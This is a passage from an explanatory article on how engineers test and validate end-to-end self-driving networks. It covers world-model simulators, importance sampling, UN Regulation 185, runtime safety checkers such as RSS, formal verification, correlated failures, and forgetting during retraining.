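At ten decisions a second, half a minute of driving is 300 steps. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the bound is 9 bad steps. Over a full minute the bound is 36, four times as high for twice the driving, although the open-loop error is still 1 in 10,000. If the car always gets back to normal within 20 steps, the bound on the expected number of bad steps in a minute falls to 20 × 600 × 0.0001, or 1.2, and it grows only in proportion to the length of the drive.

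An open-loop test doesn't measure recovery, so it can rank networks in the wrong order. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues at comma.ai, 2025) compared three versions of a steering policy. One learned only from recordings, and the other two practised in simulators made from recorded footage.

| | Recordings only | Reprojected images | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
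| Error against recorded driving (lower is better) | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
| Settled into a good lane position | 5 of 24 tests | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 tests | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The version that matched human drivers most closely drove by far the worst in the closed-loop tests. These tests ran in MetaDrive, a separate simulator with hand-built roads, so the two successful versions were not repeating scenes they had practised. But the tests covered only steering and did not measure braking, such as for a pedestrian.

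### Reprojecting recorded images

The simplest way to make recorded video respond to the car's movements is to shift the points in each image. Software estimates how far away each point is, then works out where it would appear from a slightly different position.

This method treats the scene as static, so a driver in the next lane doesn't react when the car swerves towards them. Errors in the distance estimates distort the image, and the software has to fill in with guesses whatever was hidden from the original camera. It also can't correctly render reflections and headlights from the new position, which Goff and colleagues describe as a major limitation at night.

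The distortions grow as the car moves away from the recorded path, and a network can learn to steer by them instead of by the road. The comma.ai team tried to prevent this by adding noise to limit how much detail the image-reading part of the network could pass on. They also kept the simulated car within about four metres of the recorded one. That limit is too tight for the dusk case, because a car braking hard from 50 km/h needs about two seconds to stop, and after about 1.1 seconds it is already four metres behind a car that kept its speed.

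### Rebuilding the scene in 3D

Engineers can instead build a 3D model from the recording and render it from new positions. A common method, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as small, soft-edged blobs of colour and adjusts them until the rendered images match the recorded ones.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gives some of the benefit of closed-loop testing with less computation. The network first plans four seconds of driving from a real image. It then plans again from each of several rendered views around the place the human driver had reached four seconds later, up to two metres to either side and at various distances along the road. The views closest to where the first plan would have taken the network count most. The final score multiplies the results of the two stages, so a network that starts well but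 can't recover scores badly.

Across 83 planners, pseudo-simulation scores accounted for 80% of the variation in full closed-loop simulation scores (R² = 0.8), against 70% for the best open-loop method. Pseudo-simulation needed 13 planning runs per scene, while closed-loop simulation needed 80. However, the planners received the exact positions of everything around them and no images, so the result supports the scoring method but doesn't test the rendered images.

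A separate test of the rendered images used a driving network trained only on real ones. On rendered copies of real views, its perception score fell from 46.0 to 37.6, but its planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. On views rendered from the extra positions, the planning score dropped to 44.2, while the perception score hardly changed. Cao and colleagues reasonably conclude that unfamiliar positions, rather than poor rendering, caused most of the drop in planning. But the perception score covered road surface, walkways and vehicles, and left out pedestrians. Rendering could lose a detail such as a dark coat against a dark background without much effect on an average score. Cao and colleagues also discarded scenes that reconstructed badly, and they do not claim that their scores predict driving on real roads.

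### Generating video with a world model

Because a world model generates every frame itself, it has no fixed limit on how far the car can stray. The main version of comma.ai's world model had 500 million weights and learned from 400,000 one-minute recordings. During training, the team also gave it one second of video from later in the same recording. Wherever the simulated car drifts, the model can therefore work out a path back to where the human driver ended up, and the policy learns from that path how to correct its mistake.

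To check whether the generated video followed commands, the team set a sideways move of half a metre in 1,500 runs and measured how far the car moved in the video. On average, it moved less than commanded. A simulator with this fault makes a drifting network look steadier than it is.

The video was also only 128 by 256 pixels. Through a lens with a 60-degree field of view, an adult 35 metres away would be about 11 pixels tall. That resolution may be enough to teach lane keeping, but it is too low to test well whether a network detects a pedestrian in a dark coat.

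Comma.ai then released both simulator-trained policies to 500 users for about two months. The policy from the world model steered for 52% of the distance driven and the one from reprojected images for 48%, with conventional cruise control handling speed. These figures show that people found the policies useful enough to leave on, but not how often the policies made dangerous mistakes or whether the simulator would have predicted them.

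### Other drivers in the simulator

When the car brakes at dusk, the driver behind it should brake too. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) tested three learned models that predict the paths of everyone in a traffic scene, and found that they sometimes get this wrong. These models don't produce video, but a video simulator also has to simulate what other drivers do.

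Normally such a model controls every vehicle, including the car under test. Schofield and colleagues instead made that car follow the path it had taken in real life and let the model control the rest. In one scene, the real car had stopped for a yellow light. The model had predicted that it would drive through, and the simulated car behind ran into it.

Schofield and colleagues found that this change made the traffic clearly less realistic in 35.6% of scenes for the model GUMP and 16.7% for TrafficBots V1.5, but only 0.6% for SMART. The standard measure of realism didn't reveal the problem, since GUMP had scored higher on it than TrafficBots. They attribute the problem to training in which the model controls every road user and learns to rely on their cooperation. When they retrained TrafficBots with a tenth of the vehicles following their recorded paths, its rate fell to 7.2%.

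A policy trained in the faulty version of the simulator could learn that stopping at yellow lights causes crashes. The fault would also make a test of unnecessary braking unreliable. A simulator can estimate the risk of rear-end collisions like the two on US freeways in October 2025 only if the simulated drivers behind the car react as real drivers do.

### Why safe recordings make poor simulated crashes

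Almost all recorded driving ends safely. When someone steps into the road, the driver nearly always brakes or the person gets out of the way. A world model trained on this footage may therefore generate a safe ending even when the car under test doesn't brake. The pedestrian might step back or fade into the background, and the test would record no collision.

In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues commanded an earlier world model to steer off the road, but its video didn't follow the command. They trained their own model on about four million real clips plus 88,000 from CARLA, an open driving simulator with computer-game graphics. In some of the CARLA clips, a program chose the steering and speed at random, which produced plenty of dangerous driving.

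Adding the CARLA clips, only about 2% of the total, reduced the error between the commanded path and the path in the video from 1.18 to 0.86 on ordinary driving. The measuring method gave an error of 0.58 even on real footage, so the clips roughly halved the avoidable error. Yang and colleagues had no real video of dangerous manoeuvres to compare with, so they asked people which model's video looked most realistic and best followed the command. ReSim got the most votes. However, people who can tell whether a crash looks plausible still can't judge whether the pedestrian would have been visible 0.3 seconds earlier.

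Another ReSim experiment comes closer to testing safety. It took 300 scenes in which one of two driving networks failed and the other succeeded, and used ReSim's video to choose between their plans. This scored 74.1, compared with about 47 for either network alone, 66.8 for averaging the two plans, and 94.2 for always making the right choice. ReSim's video therefore contains information about which plan will fail, but it still leads to many wrong choices.

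### Searching for rare failures

If a network brakes late in 1 of every 10,000 dusk encounters, 10,000 randomly chosen simulations will contain about one failure. Engineers get more from the same number of runs by making dangerous scenes common in the test and then correcting for it. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Each failure counts as

(how often the scene occurs on the road) ÷ (how often it occurs in the test)

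Suppose one dusk encounter in 1,000 involves a dark coat and glare from a low sun, and the network fails in a tenth of these. The team devotes half of its 10,000 simulations to such encounters and sees about 500 failures. Each failure counts as 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.002, of a failure. The weighted total is 1 failure in 10,000 encounters, which is the correct rate, and the estimate uses about 500 failures instead of the one expected if the team had simulated these encounters only as often as they occur on the road.

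This requires the team to know what to look for, so they usually combine it with an automated search. A program runs many scenes and keeps those that come closest to a collision. It then changes them slightly, for example by delaying the pedestrian's first step or darkening the coat, and runs them again.

Both methods depend on an accurate simulator and good data about the road. If dark coats with glare really occur in one encounter in 200, the estimate above is five times too low. A search for failures also tends to find the simulator's faults, because a scene in which the pedestrian flickers out of view counts as a success for the search. Engineers can catch these by watching the video or staging the scene on a track. The opposite error, in which the world model wrongly makes pedestrians step out of the car's way, is harder to catch because the search finds no crash and engineers have no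 reason to look.

### What Waymo and Tesla disclose

Waymo's simulator, the Waymo World Model, adapts Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, to generate both camera images and lidar readings. Engineers can change the car's route, move other road users, or ask in words for different weather or a different time of day. Waymo says that purely reconstructed scenes break down when the simulated route is too different from the recorded one, but that its world model stays realistic.

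Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos, so it may be able to simulate events that Waymo's cars have never recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant. This could help with the shortage of crashes in driving data. But outsiders can judge only whether the published clips look right, because Waymo gives no figures for how often its driving system fails in these videos compared with the same situations on the road.

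Tesla's public evidence, such as Elluswamy's replay of the dog walker at night, also shows only what happens in generated video. To check the simulator, an outsider would need a case in which Tesla predicted the new network's behaviour and then tested that prediction on a real street. Academic groups and comma.ai have much smaller systems, but they publish their test results, including the unfavourable ones.

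### How the UN rules treat simulators

The new UN rules for automated driving, Regulation No. 185, require simulators to "meet strict credibility criteria", according to UN News. The regulation was not yet in force on 5 December 2026. The United Nations sent the text to member countries on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, Elliot London of the simulator company rFpro summarises the draft requirements. A manufacturer must state what its simulation tools are for, along with their limits, assumptions, sources of uncertainty and numerical errors. It must also compare simulated results with real ones and explain any differences. The rules set no minimum accuracy, but require quality in proportion to the risk. For the dusk case, a manufacturer might state the lowest light level at which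 it trusts its simulated images, show how closely a rendered coat matches a photographed one, and report results for the same crossings on a test track and in simulation.

A conventional simulator is easier to validate than a world model. rFpro says it has checked its lighting, fog and camera models separately, and gives the range of conditions in which each is valid. A world model has no separate part for fog or headlights, so a team can check only the finished video, just as it can check only the finished driving of an end-to-end policy.

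Regulators also want to know which situations the tests covered. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a requirement to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind the choice of scenes, and says assessors will consider simulation, track and road tests together. Foretellix and rFpro sell tools for this work, so they have an interest in presenting the rules as demanding. According to minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests.

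The accompanying guidance was still in draft in May 2026. Under one proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors' virtual tests would be expected to stay within what the simulator can handle. According to another, no single measure can document coverage. For example, the method in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) describes each scene by who is ahead of, beside or opposite whom. This is a good way to find untested traffic patterns. But unless a team adds clothing and light to the description, the method counts a pedestrian in a light coat at noon the same as one in a dark coat at dusk.

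Regulation 171, the United Nations rule for supervised systems, has an annex on the credibility of virtual tests. The requirements of Europe's consumer crash-test programme, Euro NCAP (2025), are more specific. Carmakers must keep the same vehicle, target and environment models across all simulations where applicable, which makes it harder to adjust the simulator for each scene to get a good result.

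### What agreement with the road would look like

A close match on average would not be enough, because the failure rate in question is 1 in 10,000, and a simulator that is accurate in 99.9% of dusk scenes is still wrong in 10 of every 10,000. The team has to compare simulated and real results for particular types of scene, using the same software version for both, and should record the simulator's predictions before the real tests begin.

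The team could start with a scene where the network often fails. Suppose the simulator predicts late braking in 20 of 200 track runs with a dummy in a dark coat. If the predicted rate is right, the track should produce between about 12 and 28 failures. They should also occur in the runs where the simulator predicted them. If the simulator and the track each produce 20 failures but share only two, the overlap is no better than chance, and the simulator does not reproduce what makes the network fail. The simulator should also predict how much the network improves after retraining.

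Even a good result on the track wouldn't prove that the simulator is right about failures a thousand times rarer, which may have other causes. Only a large fleet can check those directly. If every car in Tesla's fleet used the software for 20 miles a day, the fleet would encounter about 4,200 pedestrians stepping out at dusk each day, or about 300,000 in ten weeks on one software version. A simulator that predicts one late braking in 10,000 encounters would predict about 30 over that period, and a real count between about 19 and 41 would be consistent with it.

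If a supervising driver braked before the network did, perhaps because the network was late, Tesla could use the simulator to work out what the network would have done. But Tesla would then be relying on the simulator for the cases it most needs to check.

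## Whether an independent checker closes the gap

If neither road driving nor simulation can show that the network will brake in time, a company can add a second system that brakes when the network doesn't. The company then has to show that the second system catches the network's dangerous mistakes, which may be easier than showing that the network makes none. Waymo considers this kind of runtime checker essential, while Kendall of Wayve doubts that it is worth the complexity.

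### Propose, check, fall back

Salako and Muhammad describe the arrangement as a doer, a checker and a fallback. Many times a second, the car goes through these steps:

1. The network proposes a path for the next few seconds.
2. The checker estimates where the car and other road users would be along that path, and tests the result against set limits, such as a minimum distance.
3. If the path passes, the car follows it.
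4. If the path fails, the fallback takes over and brakes, or drives the car to the side of the road.

In some designs, the checker sends its limits back to the planner for a new path before the fallback takes over. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation with a conventional planner. In 29 of 39 runs, the planner got past an obstacle it had overlooked. The end-to-end network in the paper's other experiments could not take in such limits, so the checker could only override it.

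Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, proposed putting all the safety requirements on a checker made of non-learned software. Any network mistake that the checker caught would then affect driving quality but not safety. The fallback could be fairly simple, because it has to work for only the few seconds it takes to stop. They reported success with this approach, for example with a monitor that shut down an unmanned vehicle if it went too fast. But an overspeed monitor needs only the vehicle's speed, while a checker for the dusk collision would have to detect the pedestrian.

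Researchers have also built monitors that can warn when the network may be unreliable. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists some that flag images unlike the training data and others that read the network's internal activity. These monitors don't test whether a particular path is dangerous.

### Splitting an ASIL between two parts

In a car with nobody inside, a frozen chip that stops the braking command gets ASIL D, the strictest grade in ISO 26262. The standard lets a team split the resulting safety requirement between two parts that each guard against the same hazard. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the two parts' grades must add up to the original, so ASIL D can become B and B, C and A, or D and QM.

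For an end-to-end car, the attractive split assigns ASIL D to the checker and its fallback, and QM to the network. Traceable requirements and small units of code would then be required only for the checker and fallback, which are much smaller than the network. The network would need only the company's normal quality process.

The split is valid only if the two parts are sufficiently independent. Otherwise, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains, each part inherits the original grade and the network is back at ASIL D. Engineers look for anything that could disable both parts at once, such as a shared power supply or chip. The 2019 paper extends this search to the weaknesses that ISO 21448 covers, which matter more in the dusk case because both programs could overlook a dark coat even if they ran on separate chips that never failed.

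### A following distance that engineers can prove safe

The best-known set of limits for a checker is Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. One of its rules says how far a car must stay behind another on the same road:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v₂² ÷ 2B

The rear car's speed is v₁ and the front car's is v₂. The rear car takes ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes no harder than B. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last gives the distance the front car covers. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

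Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The required distance is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres

This gap is about two seconds of driving, and it depends heavily on the settings. If the rear car could also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², 12.8 metres would be enough. If the front car might stop instantly, the rear car would need 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that cautious settings can make a car too timid for normal traffic, and they want regulators to help choose them. On a busy road, other drivers would often move into a 40-metre gap, and the car would have to brake each time to restore it.

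The proof that the rule works is fairly short. While the gap is safe, the rear car can drive as it likes within its limits. Once the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car has the response time to react and must then brake until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula allows for the worst case in that period, so the cars don't touch, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked this with the theorem prover KeYmaera X for every choice of acceleration the rule permits. They also produced monitors that compare a car's measured motion with the proof's assumptions. For example, if the front car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, so the proof no longer applies and the rear car may hit it.

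The rule would have helped the pedestrian at dusk. If we treat the pedestrian as a stopped car and keep the same settings, the formula requires a distance of 34.9 metres at 50 km/h. The pedestrian stepped out 35 metres ahead, so the checker would have called for braking almost immediately. But the proof assumes that the car has detected the pedestrian and measured the distances and speeds correctly.

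### What mathematicians can prove about the network itself

A checker would matter less if engineers could prove directly that the network always brakes in time. Most proofs about vision networks concern a much weaker property, local robustness. For one particular image x, the tool tries to prove that

the network gives the same label for every image x′ in which no pixel value differs from x by more than ε

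*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a yearly competition in which research groups compare their verification tools. One test used two image classifiers with about 70,000 weights each. The tools had 100 seconds per image to prove that changing every pixel value by up to 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image, couldn't change the label. The competition also included a classifier with 138 million weights, but some of the properties to be proved for it involved changes to only one pixel. A pedestrian who takes one more step changes many pixels by much more than 1/255, so a proof of this kind gives very little assurance about the next frame of video, and even less about a pedestrian in a different coat.

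A few researchers have proved results about a whole braking system. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*) studied a simulated car approaching a stationary obstacle from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. They divided these starting conditions into 10,000 cells and tried to prove, for each cell, that the car would stop in time under every lighting condition their model could produce.

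With colour images, they proved 4,677 cells safe, found a collision in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided. They hadn't yet analysed nearly all of the undecided cells. In most of the cells with a collision, the car starts so fast and so close that even full braking couldn't prevent it, so not all of these collisions are mistakes by the network. The work took 550 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

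This is progress, since nobody had published a result for the colour version before. But the images were 32 by 32 pixels, so an adult 35 metres away would be less than two pixels tall through a 60-degree lens. The network that estimated distance was also small, with 98,000 weights. A larger network, with 1.73 million weights, was more than twice as accurate but much harder to verify. In about ten hours of computing, the tool proved 10 cells safe for the larger network and 120 for the smaller one.

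The proof also covers images generated by a small learned model, not images from a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues point out that no formal guarantee connects the two. Even a complete result would therefore leave open whether the generated images are close enough to real ones, a problem every simulator has.

### What Waymo, Nvidia and Tesla have described

Waymo's checker is itself partly learned. Waymo calls it "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. A proof like the one for RSS would cover a limit written as a formula, but not a learned judgement about what a cyclist will do next.

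It is also unclear how independent the checker is. In its 2025 account, Waymo wrote that its main model's object lists help to validate paths on the road. The part of the model that generates the paths also generates signals for validating them. If the model left the pedestrian off the list, a checker that relied only on that list would approve the path. Waymo doesn't explain whether the checker has its own detector. Its cars do have lidar and radar, which depend much less on daylight than cameras do because they supply their own illumination.

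Nvidia runs a complete conventional driving system beside its end-to-end network. A diagram in Nvidia's product brief for Halos, its safety system, shows both receiving the same sensor data. Safety "guardrails" then pass either the network's validated plan or the conventional system's fallback plan to the controls. Because the fallback comes from a second driving system, it may be able to steer around a problem where a simpler fallback could only stop. Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes its Alpamayo driving model as paired with "independent safety checks", but gives no figures for how often the checks reject a plan or how often they are right.

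Tesla does not appear to have publicly described any separate layer that can reject the network's path. The backup chip in each car is not such a layer, because it runs a copy of the same network. Teslas also have automatic emergency braking, which could act as a limited checker, but Tesla's public statements don't make clear whether it works independently of the network while FSD is driving. Dutch regulators may have seen more in the unpublished documents Tesla gave them. Elluswamy's list of the network's inputs includes no lidar or radar, so any checker in these cars would probably depend on the same cameras.

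### The checker also has to see the pedestrian

A checker can judge paths with simple rules, but perception is harder to simplify. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) notes that a monitor simpler than the main system can detect only some of that system's errors. To find objects the main system has missed, the monitor needs another source of sensor data.

Bansal and colleagues built a lidar-based checker of this kind. It finds obstacles using geometry instead of a trained network, and is guaranteed to detect any obstacle taller than a limit that depends on the obstacle's distance. They placed it over an end-to-end driving network in a simulator and made the network ignore an obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without the checker, but had no collisions when the checker was running.

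That is a good result for a very simple situation. The obstacle didn't move, the weather was clear, there was no other traffic, and the guarantee assumes every sensor works. Bansal and colleagues say that handling people or vehicles that cross the car's path remains an open problem, so the guarantee wouldn't cover the pedestrian at dusk.

Sharing sensors makes both systems more likely to fail together. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the example of mud on the front camera, which may spoil the whole picture if the car combines all its sensors into one. The paper argues for separate sensing systems that could each support safe driving alone. Even then, some faults affect both. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a calibration fault can put objects in the wrong place while each sensor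 still appears healthy, and a software fault can freeze or delay the data before the car combines it.

### How shared failures reduce the benefit

The case for using two systems is that, if they fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want no more than one fatality per billion hours of driving, which nobody could demonstrate through test driving alone. They argue that with independent sensing subsystems, about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough. If each of two subsystems misses a danger in one hour out of 31,600, and the misses are independent, both miss one in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Each subsystem then needs about 95,000 hours without a miss to show that it meets its own target. But if just 1% of one subsystem's misses also affect the other, both miss a danger together about once in 3.2 million hours, over 300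 times as often.

Two systems can fail together even if they share no parts, because some scenes are hard for both. Suppose the network brakes late in 1 of every 1,000 dusk encounters, and the checker misses the pedestrian in 1 of every 100. If these failures were independent, both would fail in 1 of every 100,000 encounters, ten times better than the target of 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that all the network's failures come from the 1% of encounters with a dark coat and glare from a low sun. It fails in a tenth of these, which still makes 1 in 1,000 overall. If the checker misses half of the pedestrians in these scenes and about 1 in 200 elsewhere, its overall rate is still about 1 in 100. But both now fail in

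0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005

of all encounters, or 1 in 2,000. That is 50 times as often as the independent calculation predicts.

| Share of the network's failures that the checker also misses | How often the car brakes late |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent failures) | 1 in 100,000 encounters |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

An average detection rate of 99% is consistent with every row of the table, so a team has to test the checker on the scenes where the network fails.

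Some evidence suggests that neural networks tend to fail together. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found that the errors of simple networks reading the same sensor's data were correlated. It warns that independence "cannot be taken simply for granted" even when networks use different data. Those experiments don't directly apply to sensors as different as camera and lidar, which probably share fewer failures.

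Retraining the network can also change how well the checker catches its mistakes. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a learned driver with a separate safety monitor and found that improving the driver could make the monitor less effective. Suppose the old network makes ten dangerous mistakes and the checker catches nine, so one gets through. The retrained network makes only five, but they are subtler and the checker catches two, so three get through and the car is more dangerous than before. A company therefore has to test the pair again after each update, even if the checker hasn't changed.

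### Needless braking

A checker can prevent every collision with an obstacle ahead by stopping the car whenever safety is even slightly uncertain. In a second experiment, Bansal and colleagues put the obstacle in the next lane, where it was no threat. The network alone finished the route every time, but with the checker it finished only one run in ten, because the checker kept triggering emergency stops. When they gave the checker the network's estimate of where the lanes were, the car finished seven runs in ten.

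That improvement makes the checker less independent. Bansal and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds as long as the lane estimate is correct, and they treat finding lanes and finding obstacles as separate functions. But in an end-to-end network, both outputs can depend on the same weights and images, so glare that hides an obstacle might also shift a lane line.

Adding more monitors has a similar drawback. In tests on vision-based aircraft landing, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) found that combining several types of monitor caught more errors but made the system available less of the time. Stopping is more acceptable on railways, where signalling keeps other trains away from a stopped one, than in a freeway lane, where a stopped car has no such protection. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional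 Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) proposes a driverless freight train that falls back to a safe state unless three obstacle detectors agree.

Needless stops have to be rare. Suppose again that the network brakes late in 1 of every 1,000 dusk encounters. At one encounter per 10,000 km, it brakes late once every 10 million km. A checker that stops the car needlessly once every 100,000 km would make 100 needless stops for each late braking it could prevent. If one in 100 of those stops led to a rear-end crash, the checker would cause about as many crashes as it could prevent in these encounters, though it might also prevent crashes of other kinds. Even this rate would be hard to achieve, because at 50 km/h and ten checks a second, the checker could make only one false refusal in 72 million checks.

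Needless stops are also hard to count. Salako and Muhammad define a correct intervention as one where continuing would have broken a predefined safety condition, but once the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Researchers get around this by recording simulated drives without the monitor and replaying them with it switched on, so the count is only as reliable as the simulator.

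## Whether one failure can be repaired without causing others

A checker may prevent some late braking, but it leaves the fault in the network. After a collision like the one at dusk, the company will want a network that brakes in time and still does everything else as well as before.

### From a crash report to a new release

Suppose a car sends in its recording of the collision. Engineers first run the video through the same version of the network to confirm that it brakes late again. They also let the network drive the scene in a simulator, because they will later judge the repair by whether the car stops.

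They then try to work out what kind of failure it was. In *Why world models must do more than simulate*, Lou Tiancheng, founder and technology chief of the self-driving company Pony.ai, distinguishes four kinds, each with its own repair.

| What went wrong | In the dusk case | What engineers should repair |
|---|---|---|
| The system misperceived the scene | It did not register the person in the dark coat | Perception |
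| It formed the wrong intent | It registered the person but planned to drive on | The driving policy |
| It carried out the right intent badly | It planned to stop but braked too weakly | Control |
| It misjudged how others would respond | It expected the person to wait for the car | The simulator in which it trained |

With a strict end-to-end network, engineers have to infer which row applies by varying the scene. If the car stops in time for a pedestrian in a light coat, the network probably had trouble detecting the dark one. If it brakes late for both, the problem is more likely in how it responds to pedestrians. Lou warns that teams that can't tell these cases apart can keep adding data without learning what to fix.

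Next, the team searches the fleet's recordings for similar scenes. For the dusk fault, it needs scenes in which someone in dark clothing steps off the kerb and the driver brakes in time. It also needs scenes that look similar but call for no braking, such as long shadows across the road. The team keeps some of each kind out of training to use as tests.

The team can now retrain the network from scratch on all the old and new data, or fine-tune it, which means training the current weights a little further, mostly on the new scenes. Fine-tuning takes much less compute but is more likely to damage other behaviour. Either way, the team runs the old and new versions through a library of test scenes, called a regression suite, to look for scenes that the new version handles worse.

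If the results are good, the company releases the new version to part of the fleet first. Cars still waiting for the update keep the old fault. After its cars had hit chains and gates, Waymo released new software that made these collisions much less likely. The staged release took seven weeks, from 7 November to 26 December 2024, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), a filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The last of nine additional collisions listed in the filing happened on 11 December, possibly in a car that was still waiting for the update.

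### How a repair spreads through shared weights

A network with only two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose it decides how hard to brake from two features of the scene:

braking = w₁ × dark + w₂ × upright

Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not. A pedestrian in a dark coat is dark and upright, and the car should brake fully, an output of 1. A shadow on the road is dark but flat, and the car should not brake, an output of 0. With the old weights, w₁ = 0 for dark and w₂ = 0.5 for upright, the car does not brake for the shadow but brakes at only half strength for the pedestrian.

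An engineer now fine-tunes the network on the pedestrian alone. Both features were present when the braking was too weak, so the training software raises both weights equally, to 0.25 and 0.75. The car brakes fully for the pedestrian, but it also brakes at a quarter of full strength for the shadow, which was not in the new data. When a network loses earlier abilities as it trains further on new data, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

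The same thing happens in larger networks. For a small training step on scene A, the change in the output for scene B is roughly

step size × error on A × (g_A · g_B)

where g_A and g_B list how strongly each weight affects the output in the two scenes, and the dot multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Here g_A is (1, 1) for the pedestrian and g_B is (1, 0) for the shadow, so their product is 1. With a step size of 0.5 and an error of 0.5, braking for the shadow rises by 0.25.

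A large driving network uses many of the same weights for every scene, so this product is rarely exactly zero. The effect can also be helpful. For example, training on pedestrians at dusk may improve braking for cyclists at dusk. Kendall's argument that driving skills carry over to new places depends on such effects.

Weights of 0 and 1 would have handled both the pedestrian and the shadow. Training did not reach these weights because nothing in the new data penalized braking for shadows. Replay mixes old examples into the new training. If the software uses it to correct the error on each scene in turn, the unwanted braking halves every round and the weights approach 0 and 1.

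### Seven updates to a working planner

In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured how much driving ability a planner loses when a team keeps updating it. They treated two learned planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, as the versions already on the road and updated each one seven times, using a different group of real recordings each time. They then compared the updated and original versions in 56 simulations of 20 seconds each. To pass, the car had to avoid causing a collision, stay on the road, drive in the right direction and make some progress.

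They tried four ways of updating. The first and simplest changed all the weights. The second froze the original weights and trained adapters, small add-on layers with about 1% as many weights. The third also used adapters, and replayed 512 stored examples from each earlier group. The fourth combined adapters with gradient projection, which removes the part of each training step that would affect earlier scenes. In the two-weight example, gradient projection would cancel the change to w₁ and keep the change to w₂.

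| Method | PlanTF (originally passed 32 of 56) | Diffusion Planner (originally passed 48 of 56) |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | lost 19, gained 4 | lost 14, gained 3 |
| Adapters | lost 12, gained 4 | lost 28, gained 2 |
| Adapters with replay | lost 9, gained 5 | lost 1, gained 2 |
| Adapters with gradient projection | lost 9, gained 3 | lost 1, gained 3 |

In six of the eight cases, the updates broke more scenes than they fixed, and in the other two the gains were too small to mean much. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different random seed and with the groups in reverse order. The final version did not drive measurably better than the original in any of the 24 runs. On a test of 630 scenes, all eight final versions in the table scored lower than the planners they would have replaced.

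For Diffusion Planner with plain adapters, most of the damage came from the update on a group labelled "stationary". That update increased the average error of planned paths in the other six groups by about eight metres. When this group came earlier in the sequence, the next update largely undid the damage, so a company that released every version would have put one on the road that was much worse than the versions before and after it. Replay and gradient projection prevented nearly all of this damage, except when "stationary" came first and there were no earlier examples to protect.

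These planners receive the positions of nearby objects instead of video, so the experiment did not test forgetting in vision. The new data were ordinary recordings, not corrections chosen to fix a known fault, so the results are better evidence about routine updates than about targeted repairs.

### Training on old and new scenes together

Elluswamy's answer to the "whack-a-mole problem" is to train a large enough network on all the data at once. Li and colleagues tested a version of this by training on all seven groups together. On a scale from 0 to 1, PlanTF scored 0.480 after mixed training of all its weights, compared with 0.258 after seven separate updates. Diffusion Planner with adapters scored 0.822 instead of 0.318. Mixed training therefore avoided most of the damage, which supports Elluswamy, but neither planner beat its original score (0.528 for PlanTF and 0.823 for Diffusion Planner).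 The planners have only two million and six million weights, so we can't infer from this experiment how a much larger network would perform.

A company may not want to retrain on all its data each time it finds a fault. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 272 difficult scenes to test a training cycle that needs less data. They let a planner drive in simulation and looked at the four seconds before each collision or departure from the road. At each moment in those four seconds, software searched a library of 4,096 possible paths for a safe one. If there was none, it discarded the moment because there was no correction to learn. The planner then trained on the new corrections, a limited store of earlier ones and some human driving.

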